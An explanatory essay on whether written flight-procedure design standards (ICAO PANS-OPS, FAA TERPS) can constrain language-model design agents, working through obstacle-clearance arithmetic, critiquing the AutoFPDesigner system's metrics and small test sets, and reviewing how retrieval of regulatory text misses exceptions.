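# Can written design standards reliably constrain language-model agents in safety-critical engineering? The case of flight procedure design

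## What is a flight procedure, and what do the design standards require?

An instrument flight procedure is a published route, with altitudes and limits, that an aircraft follows on instruments to depart from or approach an airport. Pilots rely on one when they cannot see the ground well enough to avoid it, such as in cloud, in fog or on a dark night over mountains. A crew that keeps to the charted route, altitudes and limits should clear every hill, mast and building underneath. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has nearly 20,000 such procedures, according to *Automation Helps Create Safe Pathways in the Sky*, an article from MITRE, which runs the FAA's research and development centre.

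A departure procedure takes an aircraft from the end of the runway to the point where it joins the next phase of flight, usually the en-route network. An approach procedure brings it down in up to five segments, the last of which is for climbing away if the pilot cannot land.

Specialists used to draw these routes with pencil, overlay and calculator. The first off-the-shelf design software came out in 1989, according to Groenewald's *Flight Procedures*, a slide presentation from the Dubai Civil Aviation Authority. Researchers have now begun to give language models parts of the written design rules and let them draw the routes. Whether written rules can keep such a system's designs safe depends a good deal on what the rules are like, and they are more varied than the phrase "design standard" suggests.

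### Two rulebooks

Most of the world designs its flight procedures to Volume II of *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020), known in the field as Doc 8168 or PANS-OPS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, addresses the volume to national authorities as guidelines and expects them to take local conditions into account, so the binding criteria in each country are the ones that State has approved. ICAO also defines a flight procedure designer as a person who meets the State's competency requirements.

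The United States has its own order, 8260.3, better known as TERPS (for "terminal instrument procedures"). FLYING's *Who Draws the Lines?*, a magazine piece for pilots, reports that North America broadly uses TERPS and nearly everywhere else uses PANS-OPS, with national differences even between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Some Caribbean islands, including St Maarten, use PANS-OPS. The units for climb gradients differ throughout, with American designers using feet per nautical mile and PANS-OPS designers using percentages.

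The numbers in Doc 8168 are based on different kinds of evidence. For approaches that use the instrument landing system, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway, ICAO collected data on real approaches in bad weather, fitted a mathematical model to the data and derived the obstacle surfaces from the model. For less precise kinds of approach, ICAO acknowledges that the criteria still rest on experience and expert judgement.

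### What the designer works with

A waypoint is a specified geographical location that helps define a route. An aircraft starts its turn before reaching a fly-by waypoint, so that it joins the next leg smoothly, but starts its turn at a flyover waypoint only on reaching it. The two kinds therefore produce different ground tracks from the same coordinates.

Aircraft don't follow a planned route exactly, because navigation signals have errors, pilots take time to react, and wind pushes the aircraft sideways. The designer therefore draws a protection area, a corridor around the route, and assesses every obstacle inside it. For a straight departure without guidance from a navigation aid, ICAO sets the corridor at 300 m wide at the runway end, widening by 15° on each side. This works out to about 2.3 km on either side of the centreline at 8 km from the runway end. A tower 3 km from the centreline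 at that distance is outside the corridor, so the designer doesn't assess it.

Where the rules allow it, the designer divides the corridor into a primary area along the middle and a secondary area down each side. Each secondary area normally takes a quarter of the total width. Obstacles in the primary area need the full vertical margin, called the minimum obstacle clearance. In the secondary area the margin shrinks in a straight line from the full value at the inner edge to zero at the outer edge:

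clearance = full clearance × (1 − Y / W)

Here Y is the obstacle's distance from the edge of the primary area and W is the width of the secondary area. An obstacle halfway across needs half the margin.

For departures, the full margin is 0.8% of the distance flown from the runway end, so it starts at zero and grows to 8 m after one kilometre and 64 m after eight.

The last basic quantity is the climb gradient, the height gained divided by the horizontal distance covered. ICAO's standard value for aeroplanes is 3.3%, or 33 m of height per kilometre. The FAA's figure, 200 feet per nautical mile, is almost the same slope. Both assume a normal take-off. Under the ICAO rules, the airline is responsible for planning for an engine failure, so a compliant procedure does not guarantee that an aircraft with a failed engine would clear the terrain.

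### One obstacle, worked through

For example, a straight departure might have a hill inside its protection area, 8 km away, whose top is 230 m above the runway end.

The designer first tests the hill against an imaginary sloping plane, the obstacle identification surface. It begins 5 m above the runway end and rises at 2.5%. At 8 km its height is

5 + 0.025 × 8,000 = 205 m

The hill rises 25 m above the surface, so the designer has to address it. If the hill had been 200 m high, the designer could have kept the standard gradient of 3.3%, because that figure is the surface's 2.5% gradient plus 0.8% for clearance.

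Next comes the height that the aircraft must have reached over the hill:

230 + 0.008 × 8,000 = 294 m

The climb also starts from the point 5 m above the runway end, so the gradient required is

(294 − 5) / 8,000 = 3.61%

*Departure procedures* (2021), the African Flight Procedure Programme's training slides for staff of national aviation authorities, gives the same formula. At the standard 3.3% climb gradient, an aircraft would pass over the hill at 269 m, with 39 m of clearance where the criteria require 64 m. The design would be non-compliant even though the aircraft would miss the hill, and nothing on the finished chart would look odd.

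A designer who publishes the gradient to one decimal place has to round it up to 3.7%. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives 3.6%, which puts the aircraft at 293 m, a metre too low.

This arithmetic may be unnecessary. Under ICAO's criteria, when an obstacle penetrates the surface, the designer should first adjust the route to avoid it, and may raise the climb gradient only if that is not possible. An agent that went straight to 3.7% would calculate the gradient correctly but skip the attempt to reroute.

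The American check works the same way with different constants. A draft change to FAA's order, *United States Standard for Terminal Instrument Procedures (TERPS)*, starts the surface at the elevation of the runway end, without the extra 5 m. The surface rises one unit for every 40 along the ground, which is also 2.5%, and reaches 200 m at the hill. To get the required climb gradient, the designer divides the obstacle's height in feet by 0.76 times its distance in nautical miles. For this hill the result is about 230 feet per nautical mile, or 3.8%. FLYING's article is right that the two systems usually give about the same answer, but here a 3.7% climb would fail the American check despite passing the other.

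### The kinds of rule in a standard

The example contains most of the types of requirement in the standards. The 5 m start, the 2.5% slope and the 15° splay are fixed numbers, while the clearance and the gradient come from formulas. Both are easy to state in a sentence and to test afterwards.

Tables are more awkward to use. To draw the outer edge of the corridor around a turn, the designer needs the aircraft's speed, the wind, the bank angle and the pilot's reaction time, which ICAO sets out in a table with one row per phase of flight. The departure row gives a bank angle of 15°, a wind of 56 km/h if no local statistics exist, three seconds for the pilot to react and three more to establish the bank. For the speed, it refers the designer to a table in another chapter. The designer increases the value found there by 10%, then converts it to true airspeed using a third table. A note under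 the first table permits a lower speed where obstacles require it, provided the chart shows a speed limit. ICAO then offers two ways to draw the boundary from these inputs: a spiral that follows the wind's effect through the turn, and a simplified construction from circles.

Conditions and exceptions change which formula applies. Before any turn of more than 15°, the clearance must be at least 75 m, even where 0.8% of the distance would be less. With such a turn earlier on the route, the same hill at 8 km requires a climb of 3.75%. A designer who raises the gradient must also publish it, along with the altitude at which pilots may return to 3.3%. However, ICAO makes an exception for low obstacles close to the runway, and forbids publishing a steeper gradient that applies only up to 60 m or less. By the formula above, a 30 m mast 500 m from the runway end would require a climb of 5.8%, but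 only up to a height of 34 m, so the chart shows the mast's position and height instead. Someone who knew the general rule but missed the exception would publish a gradient that the standard prohibits.

ICAO also leaves some decisions to judgement. Strong wind over mountains disturbs altimeters and makes aircraft harder to control, and where such conditions are known to exist the clearance "should be increased by as much as 100 per cent". The designer decides how much to add. ICAO defines a mountainous area exactly, as terrain that changes by more than 900 m within 18.5 km, but it tells specialists and approving authorities to make a proper addition from experience, using operators' comments as a source of local knowledge. For the hill in the example, this discretion allows any value from 3.61% to 4.41%.

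| Treatment of the 230 m hill at 8 km | Clearance required | Height to reach | Climb gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, straight departure | 64 m | 294 m | 3.61% |
| ICAO, after a turn of more than 15° | 75 m | 305 m | 3.75% |
| ICAO, straight departure with the full mountain addition | 128 m | 358 m | 4.41% |
| FAA formula, straight departure | 73 m | 303 m | 3.78% |

Some rules that look mechanical still require judgement. Every line of the arithmetic above uses "the distance to the obstacle", and the African Flight Procedure Programme's slides discuss whether this means the shortest or the longest distance, and what to do if there is a turn. The answer on the slide is "No real rule BUT examples". That slightly overstates the problem, because ICAO does define the distances to use in turns. For a straight departure, though, its text specifies only that the measurement starts at the runway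 end, and the line of measurement appears only in a drawing. If the hill lies 8 km along the track and 2 km off to one side, the gradient is 3.61% using the distance along the track and 3.53% using the direct distance from the runway end.

The text also contains errors. ICAO gives the standard gradient for helicopters as 5.0% in one paragraph and 4.2% in another two pages later. The intended value must be 5.0%, since 4.2% is the slope of the helicopter surface without the added 0.8%. A trained designer would probably see this at once.

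### From draft to publication

A designer starts with data on surveyed terrain and obstacles, the airport's runways and navigation aids, the surrounding airspace, and the needs of airlines and air traffic control. The designer drafts the route and records the assumptions behind it, including the controlling obstacle for each segment and the reasons for any deviation from the standard. A second qualified designer then verifies the draft against the criteria. In the United States, this quality assurance reviewer essentially rebuilds the procedure, according to FLYING's *Getting a Procedure Published*. Under ICAO's process, a trained reviewer next examines the whole package on the ground, and a pilot flies the route unless the State can confirm all the data without a flight. The State publishes the result in its official aeronautical information, and database suppliers load it into aircraft.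 Because new buildings go up and criteria change, ICAO requires a review at least every five years, and the FAA reviews its procedures every two to four. The United States has 500 to 1,000 of these reviews a month, according to MITRE, and each takes between half a day and several days, which explains much of the interest in automating the work.

### Agents, and three ways to give them the rules

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives, called the prompt. The prompt can contain a question, a list of instructions or forty pages of design criteria. A tool is a separate program, such as a calculator or a terrain database, that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. The tool's result is returned to the model as text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing a step, calling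 a tool and receiving the result until it stops. A design agent produces an engineering design, and researchers have already built one for flight procedures. The loop itself does not force the output to comply with a rule in the prompt.

Engineers can put design criteria into such a system, or into the software around it, in three ways. The 64 m clearance over the hill looks different in each:

- Text encoding gives the model the criteria as natural-language instructions or retrieved passages, for instance "clear each obstacle by 0.8% of its distance from the runway end".
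- Objective-function encoding writes the criteria as constraints or penalty terms in a quantity that an optimiser minimises, so that a route with 39 m of clearance scores worse than one with 64 m.
- Formal encoding writes the criteria as code or logic that gives a definite pass or fail, so that 39 m fails and 64 m passes.

The third is already long established in this field. MITRE's TARGETS software translates the FAA's rules into algorithms. The designer enters a proposed route, the program retrieves the obstacle data and runs the checks, and the designer revises whatever it flags. MITRE reports that the software supported 95% of the FAA's procedures by September 2019, but that figure comes from the software's developer and covers only one country. Groenewald's presentation, dated December 2025, still describes flight procedure design as heavily dependent on manual interpretation and compliance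 checks. Even with TARGETS, according to MITRE, a designer still starts by weighing the safety standards against what the airport, the airlines and the controllers want, and then proposes a route for the software to check.

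## How did the first language-model design agent work, and what did it show?

AutoFPDesigner, which Zhu and colleagues presented in October 2024, automates that first proposal. It appears to be the first system in which language models design a flight procedure from start to finish. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a group of agents picks waypoints one at a time until the route is complete. The procedures use performance-based navigation, in which a route depends on how accurately an aircraft can fix its own position, usually by satellite, and need not run between radio beacons.

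Zhu and colleagues also argue that a language model can take the design criteria as text, "without additional processing". Earlier researchers had designed procedures with search algorithms and machine learning, and somebody had to turn the criteria into an objective function first. If the claim were true, it would save a lot of work, because when ICAO amended a paragraph of Doc 8168, an authority could paste in the new wording without needing a programmer.

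The main results are nearly 100% safety and a 75% completion rate. Knowing what each agent does and which rules it receives helps show how much the written rules contributed to these results.

### From request to route

Seven agents share one conversation, which runs on AutoGen, a framework for passing messages between language models and the tools they call. The Group Manager picks the next agent based on the request and the conversation so far. If a user asks for a departure from runway 02R to waypoint LUVEN (both names appear as examples in the system's prompts), the Task Agent extracts the runway and destination and sends the other agents an instruction to design the next waypoint.

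The Plan Agent then searches navigation data, notable obstacles and existing procedures. From the existing procedures, it retrieves two published routes. The most similar one that starts from the same runway guides the first few waypoints, and the most similar one that ends at the same destination guides the last few. The agent writes out its reasoning and finishes with a rough plan, such as "northeast, up to 10 km".

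The Waypoint Agent runs its own obstacle search and turns the rough plan into an exact bearing and distance, such as 21.9° and 3,551.4 m (again an example from the prompts). The Calculate Agent passes these to a calculator along with the starting coordinates. If the start is 30.593° N, 103.954° E, the new waypoint is at about 30.623° N, 103.968° E, 3.3 km north and 1.3 km east of the start. The agent's prompt includes the words "Not calculate!!!", presumably because language models of the time were unreliable at this kind of arithmetic.

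Finally, the Render Agent uses two more tools, Procedure Render and Procedure Transfer, to draw the waypoint and its protection area for the user. It also saves the completed procedure as a text file. The cycle repeats from each new waypoint until the route reaches LUVEN. The seventh agent, FixWaypoint, runs only when a person wants to move a waypoint. No agent is assigned to test the route against the design criteria.

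Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the models behind the Plan Agent and the Waypoint Agent, training them further on examples of good answers. The examples came from about 40 published departures, with more than 300 legs in total, at two Chinese airports, Shuangliu in Chengdu and Jiangbei in Chongqing. The Plan Agent's model learned to produce a rough plan from the nearby obstacles, similar procedures and the distance left to fly. The Waypoint Agent's model learned to turn such a plan into an exact position. Both agents also use chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering.

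### The rules in the prompts

The prompts contain very little of Doc 8168. The Plan Agent and the Waypoint Agent both receive the instruction "Avoid obstacles and close to destination." The Plan Agent's prompt also limits the direction of the first waypoint, which "should not exceed an angle of 15 degrees from the runway heading". The published prompts contain no other design rules, and getting close to the destination is more a goal than a rule.

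The 15-degree limit does come from ICAO. *Procedures — Aircraft Operations* (2006), an older edition of Doc 8168, applies it to the initial track of a straight departure. Just before that clause, the same edition specifies that the protection area narrows at 30° on each side where a route begins to require more accurate navigation, but no agent receives this rule. The prompts also omit the 2.5% obstacle surface, the 0.8% clearance and every rule about turns, although a route to a destination behind the runway must include a turn.

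The prompts also contain no request for an altitude or a climb gradient, and the agents produce only bearings and distances. For the 230 m hill in the earlier example, AutoFPDesigner could move the route to one side, which ICAO wants a designer to try first. If there were no room, nothing in the prompts would lead it to the 3.61% climb that the hill requires.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they filtered the rules from the standard by hand. A person decided which parts applied to a straight departure and condensed them into a sentence or two, which is additional processing and arguably the hard part. Other criteria went into code, because the tool that draws protection areas needs their dimensions. For future work, Zhu and colleagues propose retrieval, in which software searches the standard for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt.

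Even if the full text had been supplied, it would still have needed interpretation. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) reports that the wording of PANS-OPS on cold-temperature corrections has led people who work with the standard professionally to misinterpret it, partly over what counts as a "procedure altitude".

The one precise rule in the prompts, that the first waypoint must lie within 15 degrees of the runway heading, isn't given to the Waypoint Agent, which sets the exact bearing. The Plan Agent receives the limit and the runway heading, but the Waypoint Agent receives only the rough plan, the destination and the obstacles. Runway 02R points at roughly 20°, so the first waypoint has to lie between about 5° and 35°. On an eight-point compass, "northeast" covers 22.5° to 67.5°, so a Waypoint Agent that followed the plan could pick 45°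 and break the rule. The actual plans may have been more specific than the example in the prompt. If they weren't, any compliance with the limit owes a lot to the training examples, which showed the model where first waypoints usually go.

### How Zhu and colleagues scored the designs

The evaluation uses three measures:

- Flight Procedure Safety = legs with no obstacle in the protection area / all legs
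- Special Constraints Compliance = procedures whose first waypoint is within 15° of the runway direction / all procedures
- Mission Completion Rate = procedures that reach their end point within eight rounds of dialogue / all procedures

The safety measure is the percentage of legs that are safe, but an authority publishes whole procedures, and one unsafe leg makes a procedure unusable. In one test at Shuangliu, the system scored 98.18%, which is consistent with 54 safe legs out of 55. If those 55 legs belonged to eight procedures (a likely number, for reasons given below), one of the eight had an obstacle in its protection area.

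It is also unclear how much of the vertical check the measure covers. Zhu and colleagues take the highest obstacle on each leg and add a minimum obstacle clearance that depends on the type of procedure. Their definition does not include the 0.8% rule for departures or a test of whether an aircraft could climb steeply enough.

Compliance here means obeying one rule, the 15-degree limit, so a design can score 100% while breaking other criteria. In one experiment the system finished only 25% of its designs and still scored 100% for compliance, so the measure must include routes that never reached their destination. On the main test the system finished 75% of its designs, so at most 75% were both finished and within the limit.

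The completion measure also favors designs with fewer legs. The agents add one waypoint per round, so a design can have at most eight, and the published departures in the dataset average about seven and a half legs. An agent that closely imitates a typical human design will therefore only just finish in time, while one that draws a few long legs will finish easily.

### What the system achieved

In the first experiment, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on 13.5%, 25% and then 41.7% of the Shuangliu procedures, and tested the system on others from the same airport. As the share increased, compliance with the 15-degree rule rose from 75% to 87.5% to 100%. The safety score rose from 98.18% to 100% and stayed there, and completion improved to 75%.

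Zhu and colleagues then tested the best version at Jiangbei without retraining it. The system was given a quarter of Jiangbei's procedures as its store of existing routes and had to design the rest. Of the legs it designed, 95.83% were free of obstacles. Between 71% and 86% of the designs finished in time, and at least one in seven broke the 15-degree rule. Zhu and colleagues describe this as good performance at an unfamiliar airport, and for a prototype it probably is. But the 15-degree rule is stated in one plain sentence and only requires comparing two angles, and compliance with it fell from 100% when the airport changed.

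The remaining experiments, all at Shuangliu, swapped the underlying model, removed parts of the system one at a time, and brought in a human:

| Version tested at Shuangliu | Safe legs | First waypoint within 15° | Finished in eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Full system, GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Without existing procedures as a guide | 100% | 100% | 25% |
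| Without chain of thought | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Plan and Waypoint Agents merged | 95.83% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Full system with human feedback | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer and generally stronger GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works with different models. It could equally mean that the fine-tuning, the tools and the eight-round limit determined the scores. Both models date from the first half of 2024, so these percentages don't predict how a current model would perform with the same prompts.

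### Two revealing failures

Removing chain of thought had the largest effect. Compliance with the 15-degree rule fell from 100% to 0%, although the rule still applied. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the fall, but a likely reason is that applying the rule takes several steps. The model has to find the runway heading among its inputs, work out the permitted range of bearings, compare that range with the direction of the destination, and choose a compromise. With chain of thought, it writes down these intermediate results and can use them when generating the answer. Without it, the model has to produce a direction in one go from a prompt full of obstacles and example routes.

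The fine-tuning may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues wanted both agents to follow a particular pattern of reasoning, and a model trained to use that pattern may do badly without it. Completion fell to 12.5% in the same test, so the model was failing at the task in general, not only failing to follow the rule.

Those designs still scored 100% for safety, with every leg counted as safe, even though all of them left the runway in a direction that ICAO forbids for a straight departure and most never reached a destination. It's hard to treat this score as a measure of whether a procedure is safe.

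Merging the Plan Agent and the Waypoint Agent produced the opposite pattern, with 100% completion and only 62.5% compliance. Zhu and colleagues compared the number of waypoints in each design and found that the merged agent used fewer and tended to connect the start directly to the end. Completion rose because a route with few waypoints fits easily into eight rounds. Compliance fell because the first leg of such a route points at the destination, which is seldom in line with the runway. One example in the prompts puts LUVEN at a bearing of 176.73°, so a direct route there from a runway pointing at about 20° would exceed the 15-degree limit by more than 140°.

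Two of the prompt's instructions conflict here, and the prompt doesn't rank them. Anyone who has read ICAO's criteria knows that the 15-degree limit is binding and "close to destination" is only a preference. Splitting the work between two agents seems to have helped because one model settled the general direction before another worked out the details. Rewording the rule, instead of changing the system's architecture, might or might not have had the same effect.

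The merged agent also happens to provide a baseline for the safety score. It drew roughly direct routes, and 95.83% of its legs were still clear of obstacles, which isn't very surprising because Chengdu lies on a plain. A system could therefore achieve most of the near-100% safety score while doing little to avoid obstacles.

### How much did the text do?

In the fine-tuning experiment, the 15-degree rule was worded the same way each time, but compliance ranged from 75% to 100% depending on how many existing procedures the models had trained on. The difference therefore came from the examples rather than the rule's text. Those examples were published departures, whose human designers had already followed the rule.

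The agents can also get compliant answers from the store of existing procedures, because a new design can borrow its opening waypoints from a published route off the same runway. When Zhu and colleagues removed the store, compliance stayed at 100% and only completion fell, so the store alone doesn't explain the compliance. The remaining explanations are the fine-tuning, the chain of thought and the sentence in the prompt, and how much each contributed is unknown.

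Two further tests would have separated them. One is to delete the sentence from the prompt and see whether compliance drops. The other is to keep the sentence and use models with no fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues ran neither, so their results cannot show that the text had any effect at all. (It probably had some. A model that writes out its reasoning is likely to make use of a limit that is in front of it.)

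The resemblance between the system's designs and real ones should also be treated with caution. Zhu and colleagues drew the route for one departure, GURET-9W, alongside the published version, and found that the full system's route was closer to it than the reduced versions' routes were. They suggest that the system has picked up something of the style of professional designers, but some resemblance would be expected because the agents' inputs included professional designs from the same runway and to the same destination.

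Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare AutoFPDesigner with any optimiser or commercial software. Commercial software has existed since at least 1989, the date Groenewald's timeline gives for a Wavionix product. They argue instead that their system is easier to use, and that the alternatives generalise poorly and need specialist programmers. That may be right, but ease of use has no bearing on whether text constrains a design as well as an objective function does.

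The translation into numbers may also be less burdensome than the argument implies. *Multilayer Evaluation of Vertiport Departure Directions Under Urban Obstacles and Wind* (2026) deals with take-off sites for air taxis, which have no obstacle clearance standard of their own. It borrows the criteria for instrument procedures because they are already explicit, quantitative surfaces, and combines them with wind limits in a single calculation. Much of Doc 8168 is geometry written out in words. Converting it back takes expertise, but isn't a great obstacle for the simpler rules.

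### A handful of procedures

Zhu and colleagues don't state plainly how many procedures they tested, so the number has to be inferred from their scores. At Shuangliu, the compliance and completion scores include 12.5%, 25%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%, all multiples of one eighth. The simplest explanation is a test set of eight procedures. At Jiangbei, the corresponding scores are 71.4% and 85.7%, or five sevenths and six sevenths, which suggests seven procedures or a small multiple of seven.

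One score, GPT-4o's completion rate of 66.7%, is impossible with eight procedures, so it must have been calculated from a different number. A test set of 24 would account for every Shuangliu figure, but the dataset is too small. To have 24 procedures left after setting aside 41.7% for training, Zhu and colleagues would have needed at least 41 from Shuangliu alone, and the dataset has about 40 for both airports. They may instead have run eight procedures several times.

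If the number is eight, "100% compliance" means eight designs out of eight, and the 75% completion rate in the headline means six. Eight out of eight is compatible with a fairly high failure rate in longer use. Cost doesn't explain the small scale. Zhu and colleagues spent roughly $120 on all their experiments, and each design cost about $0.003 in model fees, so a thousand more would have cost about $3. They had few published procedures to compare against, but the 15-degree and obstacle tests don't need a published version and could be run on designs for invented destinations.

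The tests also covered only straight departures, at two airports. They included no approaches, missed approaches or departures that begin with a turn, which are the procedures for which the tables and exceptions in Doc 8168 become difficult.

### Errors between agents, and help from a person

Zhu and colleagues tested separately for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible statements with no basis. They ran the Plan Agent and the Waypoint Agent about 50 times in different situations. With the most fine-tuning, neither gave an invalid output. But when all the agents ran together, in about 90 tests, every agent except the one that manages the task hallucinated at least sometimes, including the two fine-tuned ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning was at fault, because the training examples didn't include messages from other agents.

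Most of these errors did no harm. In a typical case, the Waypoint Agent lost track of which waypoint it was designing, and the Calculate Agent recovered the right coordinates from earlier in the conversation. Zhu and colleagues regard this mutual correction as the key to the system's performance. It is useful, but it catches only errors that conflict with something already in the conversation. A bearing 20° off the runway heading, for example, would make the design non-compliant but might not conflict with anything else in the conversation.

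In the experiment with human feedback, completion rose from 75% to 100%. A person looked at each drawn route, read the agents' reasoning, and either accepted the design or sent a correction. The correction had to give the waypoint's number, new bearing and new distance, and Zhu and colleagues recommend adding the previous waypoint's coordinates to reduce misunderstandings. A person who gives a correction this specific has already designed the waypoint, and the system only enters it. It would have been more informative to give the agents a complaint such as "the second leg passes too close to the mast" and see whether they could repair the route.

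Gould, De Ath and Carvell (2025), in *AirTrafficGen*, tried something closer to this in a related task. Their language models generate traffic scenarios for training air traffic controllers, and initial findings suggest that the models can correct a flawed scenario from simple written comments. The models were much newer and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, Gould and colleagues first built a special graph representation of the airspace's routes, fixes and boundaries that the models could process, instead of describing the airspace in ordinary text.

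### Since 2024

No language-model system for designing flight procedures appears to have been published in English or Chinese after AutoFPDesigner, as of October 2026. The promised comparison with commercial software does not seem to have been published either. Research on language models in aviation has focused on other tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes assistants that allocate landing slots and plan flights around hazardous winds. These systems work out how to use the airspace on a given day, whereas a flight procedure stays in force for years.

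*PilotBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in light aircraft, describes it as an open question whether models trained mainly on text can reason about physics while keeping to strict safety constraints. The benchmark tests flight path prediction, so it can't show how well models design procedures, but the same doubt applies to both tasks.

Engineers in other fields have continued to build design agents for similar reasons. In *Knowledge-Driven Aerodynamic Design Agent for Supercritical Airfoils*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help shape wing sections for aircraft that fly close to the speed of sound. Much like Zhu and colleagues, they criticise existing data-driven methods for generalising poorly and making little use of expert knowledge. HEP Journals' *New LLM Agent Framework Minimizes Manual Intervention in Industrial Design Automation* (2026), which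 announces a multi-agent framework, still refers to "persistent reliability gaps" in such systems nearly two years after AutoFPDesigner.

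## What can be lost between the published standard and the model's instructions?

A design agent works from the text and images in its prompt, not from the printed standard itself, so a person or program has to select what to include. A person did this for AutoFPDesigner, and Zhu and colleagues want software to do it instead. That would save manual work, but it would also remove the only reader who knew what had been left out of the prompt.

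Selection starts from a task, such as a departure from runway 02R to LUVEN, and should list every clause that applies, but which clauses apply depends on the design. ICAO's minimum clearance of 75 m applies only if the route turns by more than 15°, and the designer must publish a climb gradient only if they raise it. Neither clause looks relevant to the original request. An agent that collects rules only at the start will miss those that its later decisions make applicable, so the agent has to search again after each decision.

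### Searching the standard

The usual way to automate the selection is retrieval-augmented generation. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for building codes. Software first cuts the document into short passages, or chunks, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way. It then selects the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt, and the language model answers from them.

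Retrieval gives the model only selected passages of a document and leaves out the rest. *DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students build a racing car. The rulebook is about 70,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, retrieval supplied at most 15 chunks of 250 tokens, or about 5% of the rules.

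Most of the 1,451 questions asked only for the exact text of a numbered rule, which a person could find in a minute. GPT-4o scored 0.885 out of 1 with the whole rulebook in its prompt but 0.186 with retrieval, often because the search didn't return the right passage. A question such as "What does rule V.3.2.4 state exactly?" contains almost nothing about the rule's meaning, so a search by meaning has little to match.

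Searching for exact words seems to suit standards better. Aqib and colleagues compared six retrieval methods on 1,436 items from the National Building Code of Canada and found that Elasticsearch, a word-matching search engine, was the most robust. But they scored each method by how closely the retrieved passage resembled the correct one, and two clauses that differ in a single number would probably score almost the same.

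*MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the Formula SAE questions again, this time to test a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with a retriever that searches images of whole pages. The first two scores below are F1 scores, which combine how much of the answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The last is the share of yes/no answers that were right, so guessing would give about 0.5.

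| Model and source of the rules | Quote a numbered rule | List all rules on a topic | Check a drawing against a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text chunks | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, whole rulebook | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini, text chunks | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-mini, page images | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Finding a rule by its number went from near failure to near success without changing the model. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the page images, which preserve headings and rule numbers. A page also holds about twice as much text as a chunk, which may have helped. Adding a keyword search raised the score to 0.95.

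Listing every rule on a topic is closer to what a designer needs, but the best score on this task was 0.56. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues point out that retrieving a fixed number of pages can't guarantee finding all the relevant rules. Repeating the search and answer steps five times and merging the results didn't improve the score. Part of the shortfall comes from the marking, because a model that lists three sub-rules loses points if the answer key lists only their parent rule.

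Putting the whole standard in the prompt avoids retrieval, but GPT-4o scored only 0.42 on the same task when given every rule. It even left out rules that contained the search word. Newer models may well do better, but Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues did not test GPT-5-mini on the full rulebook. Using the full text can also cost up to 25 times as much per question as retrieval, and Doc 8168 is far longer than 140 pages.

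Using less computation to search can mean losing relevant pages. When Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues added a fast filter that passed only 30 of the 140 pages to the main search, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 75% to 56%, because the filter sometimes discarded the relevant page. The set has only 16 questions, so this is a drop from 12 correct answers to 9, but the mechanism is clear enough, since later steps cannot recover a page that the filter has discarded.

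### Why a missing exception is worse than a missing rule

Suppose retrieval misses the general clearance rule for departures, which sets the clearance at 0.8% of the distance flown. If there is a hill to clear, the agent has no formula for the required clearance. It may search again or report that it can't find the rule. If it invents a figure instead, a reviewer can still ask which clause the figure came from.

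Retrieval might find the general rule but miss the 75 m minimum for turns. For the 230 m hill, with such a turn earlier on the route, the agent would then calculate a climb gradient of 3.61% and round it up to 3.7%. Each step follows from a real clause, but the criteria require 3.75%, so the aircraft would pass 4 m below the required height. The agent would have no sign that a rule is missing, because the general rule gives an answer on its own.

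Models are fairly good at noticing when the text they are given doesn't contain the answer. In the tests by Doris and colleagues, several replied that the requested rule wasn't in the text, although a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, made rules up. In *GEMS-RAG*, Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with current models. They wrote 150 questions about the US manual of road signs, signals and markings, including 30 that the manual cannot answer. Claude Fable 5, the best of 12 models, earned full credit on 80% of the questions. Their breakdown implies that it earned full credit on 29 of the 30 unanswerable questions but only 91 of the 120 answerable ones, or 76%.

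The model's answers lost most of their points for omitting definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and few for wrong conclusions. On questions about plain text, they scored 99.3% for faithfulness to the evidence and 89.5% for completeness. Another model, GPT-5.6, did most of the grading and also helped build the test, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Azad and colleagues also report that the retrieved evidence was "sufficient" for 93.3% of the questions, but they count evidence as sufficient if it includes a single relevant passage, page or figure. The 0.8% rule would therefore count as sufficient even if the agent did not receive the turn exception. For design work, it would be more useful to measure how often the agent receives every clause that governs the case.

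### Following references and definitions

In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) measured how often retrieval finds all the rules that govern a question. Their 231 questions concern Korean rules on research funding, which run from a statute down through decrees and notices to a manual. Each question has a fixed set of governing articles, and retrieval succeeds only if the first ten results include the whole set.

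| What the question requires | Questions | Ordinary search by meaning | Ju and Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article, no condition | 48 | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| A condition, or at least two articles | 81 | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| Many articles or several documents | 45 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| A condition combined with several documents, institutions or similar complications | 57 | 5.3% | 10.5% |

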